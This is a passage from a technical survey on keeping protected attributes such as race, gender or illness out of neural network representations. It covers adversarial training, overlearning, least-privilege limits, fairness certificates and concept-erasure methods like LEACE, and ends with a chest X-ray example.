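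Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger adversaries, higher values of $\lambda$ and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the model could no longer learn the sentiment task. They also made race and sentiment correlate in the training data, to imitate a set of CVs in which few women hold management jobs. This case is harder because race then helps predict sentiment. The attacker reached 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one. With a larger adversary, the attacker's accuracy rose to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

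The 56% result shows that a developer can't rely on the adversary's score. The encoder changes throughout training and can end up storing race in a form that this adversary hasn't learned to detect. Elazar and Goldberg advise developers to check the encoder with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data. For any one person, though, 56% is only a little better than a coin toss, and the result doesn't show that the sentiment predictions used the remaining information about race.

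Another flaw in the objective is that an encoder can raise the adversary's loss by making its answers confidently wrong. If the adversary is always wrong about an attribute with two values, an attacker can reverse its answers and know the attribute exactly. Entropy-based methods instead push the adversary's predictions towards equal probabilities for every value. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein, 2025) refines this approach and reports high accuracy on the permitted task "at moderate privacy leakage".

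Stronger attackers can still recover more from such models. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) examines networks that encode images for transmission. When the researchers gave the attacker a deeper network and ten times as many passes through the data, the leakage score of an entropy-based adversarial method rose from 0.552 to 0.571 on photographs of faces. The score of their own method, which uses concept erasure during training, did not rise. However, they trained each method only three times, and the methods did not differ significantly on a second set of faces.

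### Overlearning

Lindholm and colleagues' formula explains why a model would infer an attribute that helps to predict the answer. Song and Shmatikov found that models also encode attributes that hardly help, and called this overlearning. They trained a network to classify faces by gender on a dataset where gender and race were almost uncorrelated. An attacker could still infer race from the network's last layer 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race.

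They repeated the test with other data and with both methods of hiding the attribute. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in percent.

| Permitted task | Attribute inferred | Guessing | Nothing hidden | Adversarial training | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Gender from a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
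| Whether a patient's mortality index is above zero | Age band | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |

Song and Shmatikov conclude that hiding an attribute either ruins the permitted task or leaves the attribute readable. Some of their results support this. When they trained a model to predict the age of a tweet's author while hiding the author's identity, its accuracy fell from 76% to 58%, and the attacker still identified the right author 34% of the time from among 151. But their results for scenes are much better than their conclusion suggests. The bottleneck reduced the attacker's accuracy almost to chance and lowered accuracy on the permitted task by only 1.6 points.

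An attacker can also undo some of the hiding by training a second model to predict the attribute directly, then learning to convert the censored representations into that model's representations. When adversarial training had been used to hide race, this raised the attacker's accuracy from 53.3% to 59.4%. Against the bottleneck, it raised accuracy on scenes only from 2.3% to 3.1%.

A representation can also reveal an attribute that the model could not have been trained to hide. Song and Shmatikov trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and tested them on faces of four races. An attacker could infer race from their representations 61% to 62% of the time, almost as often as from the classifier trained on all races. Adversarial training would not have helped, because everyone in each classifier's training data was of the same race.

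The same features make it easy to reuse a model for a task it was never trained on. Song and Shmatikov replaced the upper layers of the gender classifier with new ones and trained the result to identify individual people, using 2% to 10% as much data as the original training set. The reused model was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate than a model trained from scratch on the same data. Reusing their medical model to predict patients' ages changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.4 points, an exception to their claim that reused models always did better.

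Hiding identity only in the last layer did not prevent this reuse, because someone can cut the network at an earlier layer. Hiding it in the first layer worked better. A moderate setting removed the advantage of reusing almost every layer and reduced gender accuracy by 1.7 points, but a stronger setting reduced it by 45 points.

Song and Shmatikov argue that learning cannot itself be a regulated purpose under the GDPR, since nobody can list everything a model has learned. They think regulators should control how people apply models. Their experiment can also support Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal to control who possesses a model. Anyone with the gender classifier's weights and a small set of labelled photographs can start identifying people, and a regulator may never see them do it.

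### Least privilege and its limit

Computer security has a principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. Some researchers hoped to apply this principle to representations by training them to be useful for one task and nothing else. A user could then send a company a representation of a photograph instead of the photograph. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) defines this goal exactly, ties it to purpose limitation and proves that it conflicts with usefulness. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies least privilege to language models in another sense, by limiting how much of a model's computation each request can reach.

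Some leakage is unavoidable because anyone who learns the right answer $Y$ also learns something about any attribute correlated with it. This is called *fundamental leakage*. In one set of face photographs, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31, so a service that rates attractiveness also reveals something about gender, however carefully its developers design the representation.

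Their condition therefore restricts only what the representation adds. Let $p(S\mid Y)$ be the share of people for whom an ideal observer guesses $S$ correctly from the answer alone, and $p(S\mid R,Y)$ the share when the observer also has the representation. A representation satisfies the least-privilege condition at level $\gamma$ if

$$\frac{p(S\mid R,Y)}{p(S\mid Y)}\le 2^{\gamma}\qquad\text{for every attribute } S.$$

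At $\gamma = 0$ the representation reveals nothing beyond the answer, which Stadler and colleagues regard as supporting purpose limitation. They measure usefulness on the same scale:

$$\text{utility}=\log_2\frac{\text{accuracy on } Y \text{ using } R}{\text{accuracy of always guessing the most common answer}}.$$

The theorem is that a representation whose utility exceeds $\gamma$ must violate the condition at level $\gamma$. Suppose half of all applicants turn out to be good employees, and a model predicts correctly for 80% of applicants whether they will. Its utility is $\log_2(0.8/0.5)=\log_2 1.6$, or about 0.68 bits. For some attribute, an observer who sees the representation must then be able to guess correctly at least 1.6 times as often as one who sees only the answer. The theorem holds for every architecture and training method.

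The proof relies on the fact that a representation can reveal the answer only by revealing something about the input. Stadler and colleagues assume that every answer is possible for every input, so learning the answer rules out no input. The representation's worst-case leakage is therefore just as large for an observer who already knows the answer, so the representation reveals more about the input than the answer does.

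The assumption is realistic for hiring, because a CV never fully determines how someone will perform. It fails when the input fully determines the answer. For example, an applicant's date of birth determines whether they are over 18, and a representation that contains only "yes" or "no" satisfies the condition perfectly. In other tasks, the answer is certain for some inputs but not for others, and Stadler and colleagues leave these to future work.

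The attribute that the theorem guarantees to exist may be of little practical interest. The proof constructs one that is close to the record's identity, meaning which exact input it is, with common inputs split at random into rarer ones. If an observer could guess this attribute for one person in 1,000, a factor of 1.6 would raise that to 1.6 in 1,000. The condition is also so strict that a model that outputs only a yes-or-no prediction violates it at every level below 1, because two people with the same true answer can get different predictions. The theorem therefore does not imply that a useful hiring model must reveal illness or religion.

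Stadler and colleagues tested more ordinary attributes, using about 13,000 photographs of faces labelled for 12 attributes, such as smiling, heavy makeup and pale skin. They made each attribute the permitted task in turn, and an attacker tried to infer the other 11 from the representation. For every task, the representation improved the attacker's guesses about at least one other attribute by a larger factor than it improved predictions of the permitted attribute. In the model trained to detect smiles, that other attribute was whether the person was white.

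For each task, the researchers then used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that had leaked most. That attribute leaked less afterwards, but for every task some other attribute still exceeded the limit, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. They found the same conflict with other network designs, with hospital records and with an entropy-based method on census data. But the face experiments hid only one attribute at a time, so they don't show whether a developer could hide a short list of attributes together.

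The law usually restricts only a short list of attributes. An employer may have to keep health and ethnic origin out of a hiring decision, but no rule requires the model to conceal whether applicants have oval faces. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the attributes an attacker may target could allow a better trade-off, although it would abandon the promise to reveal "nothing else". The theorem is a more serious obstacle to the restriction on reuse, because a hospital that releases a representation cannot name every purpose for which someone might later want it, and the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers them all. Adding noise would not improve the trade-off. Stadler and colleagues show that local differential privacy, which randomises each person's representation, satisfies their condition but faces the same limit on utility.

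### The price of hiding one attribute

Hiding a single named attribute also has a cost if it correlates with the right answer. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculate the minimum. In their census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn at least 50,000 dollars a year. If a model's predictions are independent of sex, it predicts a high income for the same share $p$ of men and women. Its error rate must be at least $|0.310-p|$ for men and $|p-0.113|$ for women, so whatever $p$ is, the two rates add up to at least 0.197. In general,

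$$\text{error}_{\text{men}}+\text{error}_{\text{women}}\ \ge\ \big|\Pr(Y=1\mid\text{man})-\Pr(Y=1\mid\text{woman})\big|.$$

If men and women had high incomes equally often, the bound would be zero.

In their experiment, an ordinary network predicted a high income 18.9 percentage points more often for men than for women, and was wrong about 15.7% of people. Adversarial training with a weight of 5 reduced the gap to 3.2 points and raised the error only to 16.6%. A weight of 50 reduced the gap only to 2.8 points but raised the error to 20.1%. The theoretical minimum does not explain this loss of accuracy, because even the ordinary network's two error rates added up to 0.275, well above the minimum of 0.197.

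Full independence is stricter than the least-privilege condition. It forbids even fundamental leakage, so a model that predicted everyone's income perfectly would fail. A developer can instead aim to remove only conditional leakage, which is whatever the representation reveals about the attribute beyond what the answer already reveals.

Other studies of a single attribute are fairly encouraging. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) also proves a lower bound on the loss of accuracy, but finds that adversarial methods protect well against attackers and often give the best trade-off among the methods compared. To judge whether a loss of accuracy is avoidable, a developer needs to know the best trade-off any method could reach. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021) calculates it exactly for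 a restricted family of encoders, and *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) estimates it for datasets of faces and census records.

### Certificates

A regulator could reasonably want more than evidence that one attacker failed. To certify that nobody can read an attribute, a developer would have to know how well the best possible attacker would do, which nobody can compute for an ordinary neural encoder. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem by allowing the encoder only a small number of possible outputs. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. In one of the paper's models, for example, one cell holds everyone over 24 who has at least a bachelor's degree and works in management, business or science.

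The developer can then count how many members of each group fall into each cell. Suppose there are two cells, and 60% of women but 40% of men are in the first. A decision based on the cell alone can favour one sex by at most 20 percentage points, even if the person who designs it wants to discriminate. The developer can use the same counts to calculate a limit on how well anyone can infer sex from the cell. Since the counts come from a sample, Jovanović and colleagues add a statistical margin to give a limit that holds with 95% confidence.

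In one test on medical records, with age as the forbidden attribute, a classifier trained on the cells was right 79.3% of the time. Its rate of positive predictions was 26.2 percentage points higher for one age group than for the other, and the certificate guaranteed a gap of at most 39.1 points. The researchers trained 24 more classifiers on the same cells, half of them to make the gap as large as possible, and the gap stayed below that limit for all of them.

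A valid certificate can still allow a large disparity, and 39.1 points would be large in hiring. The limits also tend to be loose. When the researchers reused the cells for new medical predictions, one certificate allowed a gap of 73 points, but the measured gap was at most 20. The tree loses some detail that an ordinary encoder would keep, and it works better for tables than for photographs or cover letters.

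*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the developer choose the largest acceptable gap and the level of confidence in advance. The software trains an encoder on one part of the data, trains an attacker against it, and measures the attacker's success on held-out data. If the encoder fails the test, the software returns no model. In experiments with census and medical data, the chosen limit held in at least 90% of trials, as intended. Older methods without such a guarantee, including an adversarial one, often exceeded the limit when someone used their representations to predict the forbidden attribute itself.

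This method works with neural encoders and gives tighter limits than the cells, but its guarantee assumes the best possible attacker, whereas Luo and colleagues use the best one they can train. A better attacker trained later could exceed the certified limit, much as Elazar and Goldberg's attackers recovered what the adversary had missed.

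## Erasing a concept from a trained representation

Adversarial training changes the encoder, but many organisations download a finished encoder and train only a small model on top of it. In concept erasure, the developer leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a function $r$ that edits each representation before the next layer receives it, to make the forbidden attribute unreadable while changing as little else as possible. As in adversarial training, the developer must know the attribute for some people to fit $r$, but does not need a list of proxies.

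### Removing one direction at a time

A linear probe computes a weighted sum $w\cdot x$, so it responds only to the part of a representation $x$ that lies along its weights $w$. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turn this into a way of erasing. They train a probe to predict the attribute and then subtract the part it reads from every representation:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

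That probe now gives everyone the same score. A new probe can usually still predict the attribute using another direction, so researchers train one on the edited representations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no new probe predicts the attribute better than guessing. The method is called iterative nullspace projection, after the nullspace, the set of vectors that a probe scores as zero.

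Ravfogel and colleagues tested their erasure method on GloVe, a collection of vectors that represent English words, using 7,500 words with a male bias, 7,500 with a female bias and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier told the male-biased words from the female-biased ones with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% after erasure. The researchers expected this, and they define protection relative to a type of classifier. An attribute is protected against linear classifiers, for example, if no linear classifier can predict it more accurately than by always guessing its most common value.

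### Fewer directions

Each round also removes whatever else lies along the probe's direction, so a developer wants as few rounds as possible. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, therefore choose the projection $P$ and the probe $\theta$ together, as opponents in a game:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n}\ell\big(y_n,\;\theta^{\top}Px_n\big).$$

The probe is trained to minimize its loss $\ell$ in predicting the attribute $y_n$, while the projection, which may remove only a fixed number of directions, is chosen to maximize that loss. If the probe is a linear regression, the best projection removes one direction, the covariance between the representation and the attribute. The first probe in the iterative method generally points in a different direction, because a regression also adjusts for correlations among the coordinates, so that method can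 delete more directions than necessary. For classifiers there is no such formula. Allowing weighted mixtures of projections makes the problem tractable, and the probe and projection are then improved in turn.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method, a single projection based on the groups' means. It hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

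### Equal means

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) say that a representation has linear guardedness if no linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must be true for every convex loss, including the usual losses for training classifiers. They prove that a representation has linear guardedness exactly when every group has the same mean representation.

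One half of the proof assumes that the mean of $x$ is the same in every group. Any linear score $b+w\cdot x$ then has the same average in every group. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. A constant guess equal to that average score therefore does at least as well as the linear score.

For the other half, suppose that two groups have different means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, and that a share $p$ of people belong to group 1. Start from the best constant guess under logistic loss, which assigns everyone the probability $p$, and ask what happens if the weights $w$ move slightly away from zero. The gradient of the loss is

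$$-p(1-p)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

It is not zero, so a small step towards $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss, which means the constant guess was not the best linear predictor.

Many edits equalise the means, including one that replaces every representation with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine map that does it with the smallest average squared change:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu).$$

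Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The matrix $W$ whitens the data, rotating and rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. In the whitened data, $P$ picks out the part of $x-\mu$ that lies along the difference between the groups' means. $W^{+}$ converts that part back to the original units, and the formula subtracts it from $x$. If the attribute has two values, the map removes at most one whitened direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

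Whitening preserves information that an orthogonal projection would destroy. Suppose a representation has two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the groups' means differ only on the first. An orthogonal projection maps a person's representation from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$. LEACE maps it to $(0.6, 1)$, because it replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second. The new first coordinate is 0.6 times the second, on which the groups' means are equal, so their means on the new first coordinate are equal too.

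Belrose and colleagues tried LEACE on short biographies labelled by gender and profession, encoded by the language model BERT. Afterwards, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, and accuracy in predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction. LEACE gives women and men the same mean representation over all biographies, but their means can still differ within each profession, which is where the gap is measured.

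### Equal means with full leakage

A hypothetical hiring model represents each applicant by two uncorrelated numbers. Half the applicants (group A) have had a certain illness, and the other half (group B) have not. The groups' means differ on the first number, so LEACE replaces it with a constant. The second number is $+1$ for half of group A, $-1$ for the other half, and 0 for everyone in group B.

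Both groups now have a mean of 0, so LEACE leaves the second number unchanged. A logistic regression trained to predict the illness will give it no weight and return the same probability for everyone. But the absolute value $|x_2|$ is 1 for everyone in group A and 0 in group B, so it identifies who has the illness without error. The next layer of a neural network can compute $|x_2|$ with two ReLU units, as $\max(0,x_2)+\max(0,-x_2)$.

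Even a linear model can treat the groups differently here. If the employer interviews every applicant whose second number exceeds 0.5, half of group A gets an interview and nobody in group B does. The theorem guarantees that the groups have equal average scores, but not that equal shares of them pass a cut-off. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks one group above the other. If the second number were $+2$ for a third of group A and $-1$ for the rest, the means would still be equal, but the score $-x_2$ would rank a person from group A above one from group B two times out of three, an AUROC of 0.67.

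### Kernels

The obvious fix is to give the eraser more features. If the developer adds $x_2^2$ to the representation, the groups' means differ on that feature, and a linear method can remove that difference. A kernel adds features implicitly. It is a formula for the similarity of two vectors that equals their inner product after a fixed expansion into more features, such as all squares and products, or even infinitely many.

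In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) played the adversarial game in such expanded spaces, then trained a network to find ordinary vectors whose expanded features matched the erased ones. Before erasure, every type of classifier they tried on GloVe predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using the same kernel averaged 59%, but one using a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel they had used for erasure. Combining several kernels did not help.

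Each kernel expands the data into a different list of features, so removing gender from one list does not remove it from another. Even within one list, the method hides gender only from linear classifiers. The edits otherwise worked as intended. On the biographies, accuracy in predicting profession fell only from 76.93% to 74.19%. On a standard test, the association of men's and women's names with science and art in GloVe fell from 1.56 to about 0.74, and the linear kernel reduced it as much as the others did.

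Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can efficiently prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering an attribute without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could hold the attribute in encrypted form.

### The cost of independence

If the representation is statistically independent of the attribute, no reader of any kind can recover the attribute from it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim for this by training an encoder to reduce the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from $n$ people as

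$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{trace}(KHLH).$$

The matrix $K$ holds the similarity of every pair of representations, $L$ holds the similarity of every pair of attribute values, and $H$ subtracts averages. The result is large if people who share the attribute tend to have similar representations. With a suitable kernel, its value for the whole population is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

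Obliviator alternates two steps. The first trains an encoder whose output depends less on the attribute but still depends on the original representation and, if the developer has them, on the labels of the permitted task. The second looks for functions of the new representation that track the useful information but do not correlate with the attribute, and passes them to the next round. After every round, the researchers train several nonlinear probes for the attribute and record the best probe's accuracy alongside task accuracy. The resulting curve shows how much task accuracy is lost as more of the attribute is erased.

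The researchers used the biographies and two collections of tweets with race labels estimated from dialect. The best earlier method still let a probe beat guessing by 8 to 12 percentage points with BERT's original representations, and by 12 to 14 points after they fine-tuned BERT for the task. Obliviator brought the probes' accuracy close to guessing in every case.

Erasing gender from the biographies also removed much of the useful information. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) compare Obliviator with their own method at similar levels of erasure. The table gives approximate accuracies in percent. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time.

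| Encoder | Gender, nonlinear probe | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 56–61 | 74 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 56–65 | 70 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 50–70 | 76 |
| LLaMA | 63 | 66–74 | 81 |

The higher figure for Obliviator in each row comes from the version that uses profession labels. Simai and colleagues trained each probe three times and counted its best result, which is a sensible precaution. But they also report only the best of five training runs for each method, which makes every method look better than it would in a typical run.

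Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced task accuracy less on the representations of more capable models. With profession labels, DeepSeek's representations lost only a little accuracy. They take this as a strong sign that the loss reflects how a particular model has entangled gender with profession, which need not be an inherent link in the world. Pont and Garth (2026) report supporting evidence in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. When they disentangled the attribute from the task before applying existing erasers, accuracy in the worst-served group rose by an average of 21.89 points at comparable leakage.

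Entanglement cannot explain the whole cost, though, because women and men are unevenly distributed across professions and full independence forbids even fundamental leakage.

### A guarantee with conditions

The method of Simai and colleagues uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input and rebuild it. The encoder turns the representation $x$ into a code $z$. The decoder receives $z$ together with the true value of the attribute $c$ and tries to reconstruct $x$. The training loss is

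$$\lVert x-d(z,c)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(z,c).$$

The decoder gets the attribute separately, so the code does not need to contain it, and the HSIC term penalises the code if it does. Later layers receive only $z$.

The accompanying theorem applies when the decoder reconstructs every input perfectly and the code is independent of the attribute in the whole population. That independence already means no reader can recover the attribute. The theorem adds that the code retains as much information about the input as any deterministic code that is independent of the attribute. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem does not show that training will reach independence. On LLaMA's representations, the probe still beat guessing by about 9 points.

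The theory also assumes that each representation combines the attribute with other content that is independent of it. CVs violate this assumption if illness leads to gaps in employment. Simai and colleagues tested such violations on artificial data by making one of three content variables increasingly dependent on an attribute with four values. At every level of dependence, a probe predicted the attribute from the code with close to the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. As the dependence grew, the code lost more of the dependent variable but kept the other two. An employer who erased illness this way should therefore expect to lose some information about work history too.

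### How much can survive perfect erasure

Perfect erasure is easy if nothing else matters, since random numbers reveal nothing about anyone. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much information an erased representation $Z$ can keep about the original $X$. If $Z$ reveals nothing about the attribute $A$, then

$$I(Z;X)\le H(X\mid A),$$

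so it can keep at most the uncertainty about the representation that remains once the attribute is known.

If a model uses four equally common representations, two only for women and two only for men, identifying a person's representation takes two bits, or one bit if the person's sex is known. An eraser can reach this one-bit limit by pairing each of the women's representations with one of the men's and giving both the same output. The output then reveals which pair the person's representation belongs to, which is one bit, and nothing about the person's sex.

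This works because the two groups have the same probabilities, 50% and 50%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues construct erasers that reach the limit when the groups' distributions are equal up to a relabelling, and they hypothesise that this condition is necessary. If the men's probabilities were 90% and 10%, one-to-one pairing would produce each output at different rates for men and women. To even out the rates, the eraser would have to assign some outputs at random, which would remove information besides the attribute.

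The limit is on the number of bits preserved, regardless of what they are about. Suppose each sex has one representation for strong applicants and one for weak ones. Giving strong women and strong men the same output, and weak women and weak men another, preserves exactly what an employer needs. If strong women are instead paired with weak men, and weak women with strong men, the output still preserves one bit and hides sex perfectly, but it is useless for hiring. A developer who wants the first pairing has to use information about the task.

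The results assume a finite set of representations, each occurring in only one group. This assumption suits a vocabulary of gendered words better than a collection of CVs. For realistic vectors, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples. When they removed gender from GloVe and religion from OpenAI's embeddings of online comments, their method leaked less than earlier ones, including LEACE, and kept about as much information as other nonlinear methods.

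### Erasing to find out what a model uses

An auditor can also use an eraser to test whether a model relies on an attribute. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from a model's representations and measured how much its behaviour changed. In BERT, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's predictions depended on it. To test a hiring model, an auditor would compare its decisions before and after erasing information about illness from a layer.

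Where a model appears to use a concept depends on how much else the eraser removes. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time and checking how well the model still filled in missing words. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection, the older method, deleted 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, with only mild effects up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Linear probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers. An auditor using nullspace projection would probably have misidentified where BERT uses grammar.

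They then erased part-of-speech information from every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted each eraser only after applying the ones before it, because an edit to one layer changes the input of the next. In the language model LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so deletion alone did not cause the increase. An older linear eraser raised the error to 3.24, which would have exaggerated the model's reliance on grammar.

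If erasing a concept changes a model's decisions and random erasure does not, that is good evidence that the model used the concept. It is not proof, because the direction that separates ill from healthy applicants may also carry legitimate information about experience. The auditor learns less if decisions stay the same. In the example with equal means, a model that computed $|x_2|$ would make the same decisions after linear erasure, because LEACE would leave $|x_2|$ unchanged.

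### What a guarantee covers

LEACE's guarantee holds only for linear classifiers, and it is easy to use a nonlinear one by accident. Belrose and colleagues note that a second classifier can recover the erased attribute from the probabilities produced by a linear classifier with several classes. An employer could cause this leak by feeding a model's predicted job categories into another scoring model.

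The guarantee also covers only the layer the developer edits. The attribute remains in earlier layers, and anyone with the weights can read it there or delete the eraser. Scrubbing every layer of a finished model prevents some of these workarounds. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained further with the erasers in place would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly.

Finally, the eraser guarantees equal means only in the data on which the developer fitted it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a classifier may be unable to recover gender across a whole set of biographies but still recover it among the nurses. To prevent this, they train each round's probe on members of a single, randomly chosen profession. Unrepresentative samples also affect nonlinear methods. When Akbari and colleagues selected tweets so that one dialect made up 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad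 ones, erasing race caused a larger drop in sentiment accuracy. An employer who fits an eraser to last year's applicants removes the direction in which illness separated those people. If illness shows up differently in this year's CVs, the groups' means can differ again, and an ordinary linear model can use the difference.

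## Erasure when the forbidden attribute is correlated with the task

A forbidden attribute is hardest to erase when it correlates with the right answer to the permitted task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, from November 2026, studies a case in which a hospital wants to help other centres detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The hospital shares a representation of each image rather than the image, and the recipients train small classifiers on these representations. The forbidden attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals invasive treatment. A participating clinic could look up which of its own patients have tubes, train a classifier to detect tubes from their representations, and apply it to everyone else's.

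The simulation used 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, on which experts had marked collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and tubes. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the 1,423 images with a tube and 11% of the images without one.

### What the diagnosis reveals by itself

Anyone who learns the diagnosis also learns something about treatment. In this collection, 39% of the images with a pneumothorax show a tube, but only 1% of the others do. This is fundamental leakage, which no edit to the representation can prevent. The representation also has conditional leakage if it helps someone tell which patients with the same diagnosis have a tube.

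Suppose an attacker knows only the diagnoses and ranks everyone with a pneumothorax above everyone without one. Take a random patient with a tube and a random patient without. The ranking is right if only the patient with the tube has a pneumothorax, and it is a tie, which counts as half, if both have the same diagnosis. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of patients with a tube who have a pneumothorax (0.88) and $\pi_0$ the share among patients without a tube (0.11). Then

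$$\text{AUROC} = \pi_1(1-\pi_0)+\tfrac12\big[\pi_1\pi_0+(1-\pi_1)(1-\pi_0)\big] = 0.5+\frac{\pi_1-\pi_0}{2}.$$

Let $\beta=\pi_1-\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is negative, the attacker can reverse the ranking, so the diagnosis alone can reveal at most $0.5+|\beta|/2$. For the X-rays, this ceiling is 0.886.

If an attacker's AUROC exceeds 0.886, the representation must reveal more than the diagnosis. A lower score is inconclusive, because the attacker may detect the tube well but infer the diagnosis poorly. The researchers therefore also give the attacker the diagnosis and calculate the AUROC only over pairs of patients with the same diagnosis, so that the diagnosis alone scores 0.5.

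### Why the two kinds of erasure conflict

LEACE gives patients with and without a tube the same mean representation, so every linear score has the same average in both groups. Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averaged 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not they have a tube. It would then average 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the others, so no such score can exist after LEACE.

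The gap between the two groups equals $\beta$ times the difference between the score's averages for the two diagnoses. If $\beta$ is not zero, the gap closes only when the score has the same average for both diagnoses, which makes it useless for detecting pneumothorax. So a representation that keeps a linear signal about the diagnosis can hide the tube from linear readers either across the whole population or within each diagnosis, but not both.

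A useful score can satisfy LEACE only by treating patients with the same diagnosis differently. For example, it could be 0.77 lower for everyone with a tube:

| | No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Tube | −0.77 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The group averages now match, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score whether a patient has a tube. The score is also worse at identifying collapsed lungs, because a treated patient with a collapsed lung gets 0.23, close to a healthy patient's 0.

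Stronger erasers such as Obliviator aim to make the representation fully independent of the attribute. The same argument then applies to the whole distribution of a score instead of its average. If the tube and the diagnosis are correlated, a representation that is independent of the tube and still informative about the diagnosis must contain information about the tube among patients who share a diagnosis, for at least one diagnosis.

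Even when the forbidden attribute is uncorrelated with the task, a release that is independent of the attribute can fail to protect it. Let $W$ be the diagnosis and $Z$ the tube, each 0 or 1, and suppose they are independent coin tosses. The hospital releases $E' = W \oplus Z$, which is 1 exactly when the two differ. Half the patients with a tube have $E'=1$, and so do half of those without, so $E'$ alone reveals nothing about the tube. But someone who knows that a patient has a pneumothorax and sees $E'=0$ can infer that the patient has a tube. Recipients often know the diagnosis, since the hospital may send it as a training label.

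### Erasing within each diagnosis

A proposed variant of LEACE, called task-conditional, finds the difference between the mean representations of patients with and without a tube, separately for each diagnosis, and removes those two directions. It doesn't try to remove the difference between the diagnoses. The hospital needs tube and diagnosis labels to fit the eraser, but then applies the same formula to every image, including images without a diagnosis.

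They fitted each eraser on one group of patients, trained the attackers on a second and tested everything on a third. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. Each attack uses either a linear classifier or a small neural network, whichever did better in validation, unless the row specifies one.

| What someone predicts | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
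| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, with a linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, with a neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

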